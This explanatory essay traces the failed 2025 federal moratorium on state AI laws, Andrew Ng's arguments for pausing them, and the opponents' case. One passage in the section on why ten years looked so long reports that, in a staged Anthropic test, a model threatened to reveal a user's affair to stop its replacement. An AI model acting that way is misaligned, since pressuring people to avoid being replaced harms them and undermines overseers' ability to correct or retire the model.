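# Andrew Ng's support for a federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025)

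## The proposed ban on state AI laws and its defeat in the Senate

Andrew Ng is an AI researcher and teacher who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), a letter published on 9 July in his newsletter, The Batch, he said he was disappointed that Congress had just passed a large budget bill without a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He conceded that a ten-year blanket ban was perhaps "a step too far", but thought a pause of some kind would have done more good than harm.

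Ng had taken a similar position in April 2023, when he and the AI scientist Yann LeCun held an online event to argue against a proposed six-month pause in AI development. In *On Pausing AI* (2023), the policy analyst Adam Thierer recommended the event and reported the speakers' view that governments should deal with risky uses of AI and let the underlying technology develop. Thierer later proposed the kind of moratorium whose defeat Ng regretted in 2025.

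### The "learning period"

Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. In May 2024 the institute published his proposal, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He counted more than 700 AI bills before Congress and the state legislatures and asked Congress to hold off new rules while officials learned which problems needed them. His "learning period" would have blocked any new general AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and it would have overridden state laws that interfered with a national market. He modelled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out online commerce for special taxes, and on a 2004 law that kept federal regulators away from the new commercial human spaceflight industry. He would have left some fields, such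 as education, insurance and law enforcement, to the states, but he admitted that the line would be hard to draw because AI touches almost every field.

He repeated the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024, in testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024). On 3 April 2025 he presented it to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By then, more than 900 AI bills had been introduced in three months, according to *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). Six weeks later the same committee approved a moratorium.

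The text the House committee approved would have restricted states more than Thierer's plan. It would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws they had already passed, while his plan was aimed mainly at new rules. It would also have left the federal government free to regulate, whereas Thierer had wanted to restrain federal agencies too.

### What the House bill barred

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Congress can also preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that says states may not do a certain thing. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide written from the supporters' side, classifies the moratorium as express preemption.

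The proposed ban was in section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. It would have barred states, counties and cities, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition would seem to cover an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

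Provisions that carry a criminal penalty escaped the ban altogether. For everything else the bill set out three conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to clear legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits, zoning and procurement so as to speed its adoption.
- The law could place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for instance) unless federal law imposed it, or unless a generally applicable law imposed it equally on non-AI systems that do a comparable job.
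- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Much of the dispute over the ban's reach is about whether a state law must meet all of these conditions to be exempt, or only one. Frazier and Thierer listed them as separate exemptions, so a consumer-protection law that treats AI like any other product would survive. But the bill joins the conditions with "and". Read literally, it would exempt a general law against fraud or discrimination only if the law's main purpose were also to promote AI, and no such law has that purpose.

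Supporters could answer that a law that never mentions AI does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exemption. Courts also tend to presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it says so clearly. Frazier and Thierer thought this presumption might lead judges to read the bill narrowly, though they acknowledged that it left "regulating" undefined and that lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies to express preemption. Opponents read the word broadly, arguing in an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that the Supreme Court counts common law and product-liability claims as regulation, so the moratorium would leave people injured by an automated system unable to sue its developer.

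Clearer drafting would not have resolved every ambiguity. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians against unauthorised copying of their voices. Legislators plainly passed it because of AI, but it covers copying by any technical means, so nobody can be sure whether a court would consider it generally applicable.

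It was also unclear whether the ban would cover data centres. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned in May 2025 that it would weaken state control over where companies build them and how they run. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, an attack on Republican candidates from the 2026 election campaign, defends that reading. It notes that the bill counted hardware and utilities that operate partly "using artificial intelligence" as AI systems, and argues that the exemption for faster zoning makes most sense for buildings. The zoning point is fair, but a building that houses AI is not obviously a system that operates by means of it, and the bill never mentions data centres.

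The text set no federal AI standard to replace the state laws. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems and imposed no duties on AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless claimed, while defending the Senate's later version, that the bill created "a single national standard for AI".

Frazier and Thierer did not think a replacement was necessary. Existing federal law and general state law would still apply, Congress could pass AI rules at any time, and in the 1990s it had removed state barriers to telecommunications and internet commerce without building a new regime. LawAI accepted that Congress sometimes preempts state law to deregulate, but argued that it had never done so on this scale. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place state law on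 airport zoning, damaged luggage and many other matters. A ban on all state laws regulating aeroplanes would have been unthinkable. The comparison is a stronger argument against the breadth of the House text than against a pause.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a bill on spending and revenue pass by simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator may object to a provision that has no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

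The House had no such rule. Its Energy and Commerce Committee met for more than 26 hours on 13 and 14 May and voted 29 to 24 against an amendment from its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the moratorium. Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the full House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the day the article appeared. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thought the provision could not survive the Senate. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) argued that a ten-year ban on state laws could hardly be a necessary condition of buying new software for the Commerce Department.

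Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposed ban in early June. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that his text dropped the direct ban and made a pause in state AI regulation a condition of federal funding. The funding would come through Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion programme of grants for internet connections, to which the bill would add $500 million. A condition on spending has a much better claim to be a budget matter, and Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) treated the change as a way past the Byrd Rule. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on Saturday 21 June.

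Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state would be risking. Cruz told CFO Dive that the condition covered only states that chose to seek a share of the new $500 million. Cantwell believed it applied to all $42.45 billion that the government had already allotted to states and territories. On 25 June Cruz issued new text calling the moratorium a "temporary pause", and his committee stressed that joining was voluntary. Cantwell replied that he was still holding the broadband money "hostage", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

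By the next day, the parliamentarian had reopened her review and wanted the provision rewritten, senators told Axios in *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June she ruled that the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) interpreted this to mean that the text had to state this limit plainly.

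In *The AI Moratorium*, LawAI lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with Cruz that one subsection attached the moratorium only to new money. But another subsection let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the terms, and it set no limit on which funds. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money faced a smaller risk. If the department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get it back.

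Cruz's office conceded much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by 30 June the office was saying states could lose existing money only if they had taken the extra funds. Cantwell's remaining complaint was that Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could force states to take the extra funds.

The lawyers saw another Byrd Rule problem, on which the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled. As written, the moratorium probably allowed companies to sue to block a state from enforcing its AI law. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a grant condition binds the federal government and the state that takes the money, and cannot give legal rights to anyone else.

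### The five-year compromise and the vote

By 25 June, Cruz's fellow Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri had come out against the original moratorium. If every Democrat voted to strike it, four Republican votes would be enough. Blackburn was mainly worried about children's safety online and the musicians whom the ELVIS Act protects. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

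The listed laws would stay in force only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that same night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the law Blackburn wanted to save would probably fail this test. At best, they expected years of lawsuits over the phrase. The R Street Institute, which supported the moratorium, described the exceptions as a clarification in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, since the Senate text already exempted generally applicable laws. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

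Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day, late on Monday 30 June, during a marathon session of Senate votes on amendments. In a statement to MeriTalk for *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said the language could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal protections before preempting state laws, which she did not oppose in principle, and named the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. Until Congress passed such protections, she would not stop states from passing their own.

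She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike the whole section, joined by Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins. The Senate agreed to it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, listed as Record Vote 363 in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senators had never adopted the five-year compromise, and both Cantwell's office and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) described the deleted provision as a ten-year ban.

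The margin is a poor guide to what senators thought of state AI laws, since Cruz himself voted to strike the provision. After Blackburn withdrew her support and Collins sponsored the amendment, the Democrats already had the four Republican votes they needed within reach, and Cruz's side had little to gain from a recorded defeat. The vote does show that Cruz had failed to find wording that could hold even a Republican majority together. Republicans objected to losing state laws they valued and to the risk to broadband grants, and a majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the provision.

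Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie (Mintz, *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). President Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium, and Ng's letter appeared five days later.

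## Ng's argument for pausing state AI laws

Ng's letter of 9 July opened issue 309 of The Batch, and he made the same argument on X. The X post's date, 11 July, comes only from a news aggregator item, Blockchain.News' *US Congress Passes Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill Without AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025). Both the letter and the post came after the Senate's vote.

Ng does not seem to have publicly backed the moratorium before that vote. Six days earlier, in *Judge Rules Training AI on Copyrighted Works Is Fair Use* (2025), he listed three threats to AI progress. One was regulatory capture, or companies shaping rules for their own benefit, which he feared would stifle open-source AI in the name of safety. He did not mention the moratorium, which was then before the Senate. His other weekly letters between mid-May and the vote opened with topics such as science funding, immigration and learning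 to code.

### Why Ng wanted to give regulators time

Ng argued in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that when an AI technology is new, few people understand it, and companies can get away with saying almost anything about its benefits or dangers. Journalists and social media users cannot check the claims and tend to repeat them. Some businesses use such claims to frighten regulators into passing laws that hold back their competitors, especially developers of open-source models, which anyone may download, run and modify. In his view, a moratorium would stop regulators from passing bad laws while they learn what the real risks are.

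Ng had explained the motive more fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, apparently in late 2023. He argued that a company that sells access to its own model would rather not compete with a free one. If the government requires licences or burdensome reports, the large company can afford them and a newcomer may not be able to. Ng thought fear also benefited non-profit groups, which could raise money to fight imaginary dangers, and individuals, who could collect speaking fees. He accepted that some people raising alarms were sincere.

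Ng has commercial interests in the debate. The Batch discloses that he sits on Amazon's board, and he runs the investment firm AI Fund. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which develops proprietary models, in March 2024, so his interests do not all favor the same policies. Investors have also lobbied on his side. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, Ng thanked the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, among others, for helping to defeat it.

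In any case, a person who profits from a warning may still be right. Ng's argument needs some independent reason to think that the warnings are exaggerated, and his Senate statement contains his most explicit attempt at one. He took a scenario in which AI causes human extinction within 100 years and estimated the chance of each step:

- A leading AI system goes wrong and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
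- Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million per century. Ng described this as an illustration of the method and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If developers build their leading systems in similar ways, the others may share a flaw that turns one of them against people, and 1 in 100 could then be much too low for the second step. The estimate also covers only one route to extinction. Ng asked the government to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to work out better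 numbers. His 2025 letter contains no such plan for using the time a moratorium would provide.

Ng gave two examples of regulators learning. At the Insight Forum, senators of both parties heard from many interested groups and, he said, came to support innovation and dismiss fears of an "AI takeover". In the European Union, regulators relaxed parts of the AI Act after realising that many of its protections were not helpful.

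Neither example involved a moratorium. The senators learned by holding meetings, and the Europeans learned after they had passed their law. Ng also praised Texas legislators for narrowing a bill he disliked before they passed it. A defender of state laws could cite these cases as evidence that legislators correct their mistakes without a moratorium.

In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, published on 2 October 2024, Ng wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised, and that he wished the California bill had never reached the governor's desk. Opponents of such bills may have to defeat them again in every state, every year. In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng argued that one state's bad law could stifle AI development across the country and perhaps the world.

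Ng also expected many states to write worse rules than the federal government because they have fewer resources for understanding AI. And if each state wrote its own rules, he argued, businesses large and small would have to comply with a changing patchwork.

### Rules on the technology and rules on applications

Ng supports some AI regulation. He judges a rule by whether it applies to the technology or to an application of it. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024), he defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways to solve various problems, and an application as an implementation designed to meet a particular customer need.

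Ng's usual example is the electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close or sell only motors too weak to be useful, and that would eliminate blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. Regulators who look at the finished products can weigh the particular risks of blenders and ban some kinds of munitions outright.

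The comparison also explains why Ng objects to rules that single out AI models by size, usually measured by the computing power used to train them. He told the Senate forum that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but somebody could use either in a dangerous medical device or to steer a nuclear weapon. He thought it made sense to regulate medical devices and weapons, but not motors.

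In the 2025 letter, Ng compared AI to a hammer instead of a motor. Making an AI developer prevent harmful uses of its model, he wrote, is like holding a hammer's maker liable when someone uses it to do harm. His argument rests on a technical claim he made in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful purposes. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can undo that with some further training. Users have also found ways to trick proprietary models into giving harmful answers. If the law requires a guarantee against harmful use, which no developer can give, the safest course for an open-source developer is to release nothing.

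The hammer analogy fits an open-source model better than a commercial chatbot. A toolmaker has no control over how a hammer is used once it is sold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close a customer's account, so it has some, but not complete, control over how people use its product.

Ng accepts a fairly wide range of rules. In the 2025 letter he gave as examples a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography and rules against misleading marketing. In his 2024 TIME opinion piece, *The Problem With California's AI Bill*, he welcomed the Senate's passage of the Defiance Act, which would let victims of such deepfakes sue, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews. He has also supported safety rules for medical devices and self-driving cars, anti-discrimination rules for software that decides on loans or insurance, and standard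 ways of marking AI-generated content.

In his Senate statement, Ng called for stricter rules on applications as they reach more people, and for laws that let government agencies, academics and journalists obtain information from large platforms. He included generative AI companies, arguing that one that chats with 100 million users poses a much greater risk than a research project with 100 users. He would therefore accept compulsory disclosure by a large AI company if the requirement were based on its number of users. He objects to requirements based on model size because they could apply to a developer with few users and no revenue.

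### His complaints about three state bills

Ng named three state bills that he thought regulated AI technology rather than its applications. He had fought the best known, California's SB 1047, throughout the summer of 2024. In his 2025 letter, he complained that the bill placed ambiguous or technically infeasible requirements on the makers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

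He had given the details in a July 2024 letter, in the issue *AI’s Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon’s Agent Builders, Claude’s UI Advance*. The bill then made developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had met its requirements, which included analysing the "critical harms" a model might reasonably cause or enable. Ng pointed out that leading researchers disagreed about what those harms were. Some developers also had to adopt protections "appropriate" to the risks, and researchers disagreed about what was appropriate too. A developer might take precautions that seemed reasonable at the time, and a jury might decide years later that they were not.

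He also objected to a proposed Frontier Model Division, whose five-member board could set standards, charge fees and change the computing-power threshold for its oversight. He thought lobbyists could easily capture such a small board. This objection was partly to the regulator's design, which legislators could change without abandoning the bill.

By late August, California's legislators had removed the bill's criminal perjury provision and exempted developers from some requirements below thresholds of $10 million or $100 million, depending on the work. Ng wrote in TIME that some amendments had made the bill "less bad", but he still wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He argued that even the amended version would force companies to hire lawyers and would discourage the release of open models, which academic researchers need to find and fix safety problems. Newsom vetoed the bill at the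 end of September.

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it when Ng wrote his July letter. He called the bill's requirements ambiguous and unreasonable, and thought it would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, warned New York's legislative leaders that the bill would make developers liable for later uses they could not control and would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models in the state. New York eventually enacted a version that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), matches rules California had already adopted.

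Ng's third example was the first draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which he thought shared many of SB 1047's faults. In his view, developers would have struggled to comply, and their efforts would have amounted to "safety theater". He was much happier with the version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in late June 2025. It focuses on specific applications, sets up an advisory council and a regulatory sandbox (a scheme for testing new products under lighter rules), and puts more of the burden on government agencies than on private companies.

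The 2025 letter covers each bill in a few sentences, and Ng did not identify any clause of the New York bill or the Texas draft that a developer could not obey. His case against SB 1047 is much better supported because he had gone through its text the year before.

### A shorter and narrower pause

Ng conceded that ten years may have been too long and suggested a moratorium of perhaps two years that covered only "the most problematic regulatory proposals", partly because he thought it might have had a better chance of passing. He still believed that the proposed moratorium would have been a net benefit to society.

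Most of Ng's reasons support the narrow version of the moratorium but offer little support for the blanket version. His account of regulatory capture concerns laws that burden open-source developers, which a ban on deepfake pornography does not do. His argument that legislators don't yet understand AI also applies only to some laws. Legislators may need years to understand what a frontier model could do, but they already understand how deepfake pornography harms its victims, and a state doesn't need much technical expertise to ban misleading advertisements.

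The patchwork argument applies to rules on applications as well as rules on models. A company that sells hiring software in 50 states may find 50 different rules on applications as burdensome as 50 rules on models. But unless Congress passed a national law during the two-year pause, states could go back to writing different laws once it ended. If the patchwork is the main concern, the remedy is lasting federal preemption.

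The House's ban would have covered much more than the bills Ng disliked. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) cited Stanford researchers' count of 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016, and reported that the moratorium threatened 20 existing laws in California alone. The lawyer Omer Tene estimated in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would also have stopped more than 1,000 bills pending in state legislatures. Many of those would have failed anyway, but Ng had named only three state bills as harmful, and one of them had already become law in a form he could accept.

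The moratorium would also have covered laws of the kind Ng approved. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the House exempted state laws with criminal penalties only late in its work on the bill. That exemption would have protected a state law that made deepfake pornography a crime, but not one that only let victims sue, as the Defiance Act was meant to do federally. A general law against deceptive advertising had a reasonable claim to survive, though lawyers disagreed about the bill's wording. The claim was much weaker for a law written specifically for AI advertising. Even the final Texas act was at risk wherever it restricted private companies' use of AI.

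The five-year compromise that Senators Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on was closer to Ng's position because its exemptions included laws on deceptive practices and the misuse of a person's likeness. Ng did not discuss the compromise or explain how Congress should decide which proposals were the most problematic. One possible rule, based on his own distinction, would bar states for two years from imposing duties on people for developing or releasing a general-purpose model, but still let them restrict particular uses. This rule would have blocked SB 1047 and the RAISE Act but not the deepfake laws.

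### From a pause to federal preemption

Ng has opposed restrictions on open-source AI since well before the moratorium. In November 2023 he told meetings of the World Economic Forum and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation that governments should not pass rules that stifle open-source AI, as he recounted in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). In 2026 he went further than the pause he had suggested in 2025.

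On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI, asking Congress to replace differing state laws with a more uniform federal approach. The framework did not itself change the law, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Ng endorsed its proposal to preempt state laws that limit AI development. He also approved of letting states control zoning, enforce general consumer-protection laws, and decide how they use AI themselves.

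This is close to the narrow scope he had wanted in 2025, but without the two-year limit. It also does not address state laws written specifically for harmful applications of AI, which neither limit the development of models nor count as general consumer law. Ng wrote in the same letter that he supports limiting harmful applications, but he did not say whether states should be free to impose those limits. The National Governors Association wants states to have that freedom. It has called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, as Stanciuc reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026).

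In 2025 Ng had mostly blamed businesses that wanted to hobble their competitors, but he now described an "anti-AI coalition" that had failed in Washington and moved to the states. He cited a British group's study of which messages turn people against AI. It found that warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. He compared the result to the fear of nuclear power, which he said oil companies had encouraged and which had led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. But a study of which messages persuade people cannot show which are true, and Ng agreed that each of these subjects deserved serious attention.

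Around the beginning of June 2026, Ng accepted that one of the dangers was real. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he discussed a White House executive order on frontier models that followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software. He expected such tools to help defenders in the long run, because defenders can repair the flaws they find. Until then, attackers might find weaknesses that poorly funded defenders had missed. He had described much the same risk to the Senate in 2023, using the example of a foreign state attacking a regional bank.

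The order stepped up defensive work and set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share their models with the government. Ng judged it "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. The scheme applies to developers of frontier models regardless of how customers use the models, so it falls on the technology side of his distinction. He seems to have accepted it because it was voluntary and addressed a danger he considered legitimate.

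He remained wary of anything stricter. He noted that many states require hundreds of hours of training before a person may braid hair for a living, and said he would prefer no rule at all to one like that. He argued that governments unsure of their ability to strike a balance on AI should slow down, because in many cases "no regulation will be better than over-regulation."

By August he was again accusing a "handful" of large AI companies of fear-mongering, in a video interview summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He argued that a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model does not want somebody else to release a comparable one for free. The AI Wire cautioned that Ng had not demonstrated these claims about the companies' motives.

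## The case for keeping state AI laws

Most opponents of the moratorium made their case in May and June 2025, before Ng's letter appeared. None of the leading opponents seems ever to have answered him directly, and he was not replying to them either.

### What state officials expected to lose

On 3 June 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter asking it to drop the moratorium. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House of Representatives, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in South Dakota's Senate. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, several advocacy groups organised the letter, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit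 that campaigns on AI policy.

The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so fewer than 4 per cent of them signed. The opposition of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, is better evidence of what the legislatures wanted. One of its legislative directors told Vermont legislators that the conference based its opposition on a resolution approved unanimously at its August 2024 summit (Tabin, *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, 2025).

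The 260 legislators complained that Congress had long failed to act on online privacy and the harms of social media. If states had to wait for Congress on AI too, people could go without protection for years. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports the moratorium. It argues that state laws give Congress an excuse to avoid hard decisions, and that Congress would feel much more pressure to legislate if states had to stop. Privacy law does not fit this argument well, because Congress had not passed a comprehensive consumer privacy law by 2018, even though no state had one until California passed its own that year.

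The legislators also thought that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress or federal agencies. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) gives an example from his own state. Massachusetts passed a law similar to the Take It Down Act, the federal law against sharing AI-generated revenge pornography, almost a year before Congress did.

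The states' attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, were more worried about laws already in force. Forty of them wrote to Congress in May that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, some of them many years old, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) goes through state laws field by field and estimates how likely the moratorium was to void each one. It concludes that the ban could leave a "regulatory vacuum" in several areas of technology policy, with no federal rules to replace the state laws. These estimates depend on how courts would have read the exemption for generally applicable laws, which supporters thought would protect many more of them.

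The officials' last argument was that states are "laboratories of democracy". When states try different rules, Congress and the other states can see which ones work. The journalist Gideon Lichfield used this argument against Thierer's idea of a "learning period", writing in *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* that it was hard to think of a better way to learn than running 50 experiments at once. This is probably the closest anyone came to answering Ng, who also wanted a pause so that regulators could learn.

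The laboratory argument is weaker if companies find it easier to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to build a different product for each state, because people in every state then live under the same rule and there is little to compare. Ng similarly warned that one state's bad law could affect the whole country. The laboratory argument works better for rules on local uses of AI, such as a state's own purchases of AI or its health insurers' use of it, than for rules on how companies train their models.

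Many Republicans added a constitutional objection. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported that Utah state senator Heidi Balderree, speaking at an event in late June, called federal interference with the states "a constitutional issue." Guffey warned at the same event that children would die if states could not regulate AI, citing a Florida teenager who died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion. He promised that if the moratorium passed, he would pass an AI law just to challenge the moratorium in court.

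The next day, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision from a bill they otherwise supported. They objected that Congress was taking away a state power without a proper public debate. The bill had passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later admitted that she had missed the provision and would have voted against the bill because of it, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

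### Why ten years looked so long

People who expected AI to change quickly saw the length of the ban as one of its worst features. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the New York legislators who sponsored the RAISE Act, objected to it on 12 May, the day before the House committee began its debate. They argued in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that AI is not a static product, so nobody can declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google for five years, called ten years "a lifetime in technology".

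Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times opinion article on 5 June. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". He understood why people wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal ‘too blunt’* reported. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

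He gave an example from a staged test of Anthropic's latest model. A user told the model that he would soon replace it. The model had access to his emails, which showed that he was having an affair, and it threatened to forward them to his wife unless he dropped the plan. Anthropic had reported this a few weeks earlier. If a model can still surprise its own developer, legislators are unlikely to foresee in 2025 which state powers they will need in 2034.

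The Senate could have imposed the ban with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but it would usually have needed 60 votes to pass real rules to replace it. Supporters could reply that Congress would remain free to act at any time, but the higher threshold would have made acting harder.

Rapid change is also a reason for caution about passing laws, because a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. Ng wanted regulators to wait for roughly this reason. The disagreement is partly about whether a bad law or a mistaken moratorium is easier to correct. A state can amend a bad law at its next session, though companies may already have paid to comply or decided not to release a model. Under a moratorium, the state cannot respond to a new danger until the ban ends or Congress acts. Amodei's forecast also counts against the shorter, two-year pause Ng suggested, because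 Amodei thought AI might transform the world in those same two years.

Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard instead. It would require AI developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce any risks, and, before releasing a model, disclose what they had done in response to the test results. He thought this would help Congress decide whether it needed to do more. A moratorium would have given legislators time to learn about AI but no new information, which his standard was meant to provide.

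Ng's suspicion of large AI companies applies to this proposal, because Anthropic already published such test results voluntarily. A law requiring them would be easy for Anthropic to follow and might be harder for a rival. But Amodei also wanted state laws to be narrow and not too burdensome, and publishing test results is a much lighter requirement than the licensing Ng feared most.

Kristin O'Donoghue, a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the fullest argument against the moratorium in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025), published in the online publication AI Frontiers. She agreed with supporters that differing state laws are costly. Colorado and Utah, for example, require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each, which is harder for a start-up than for a large firm. But she knew of no clear case in which a company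 could not obey two states' AI laws at once.

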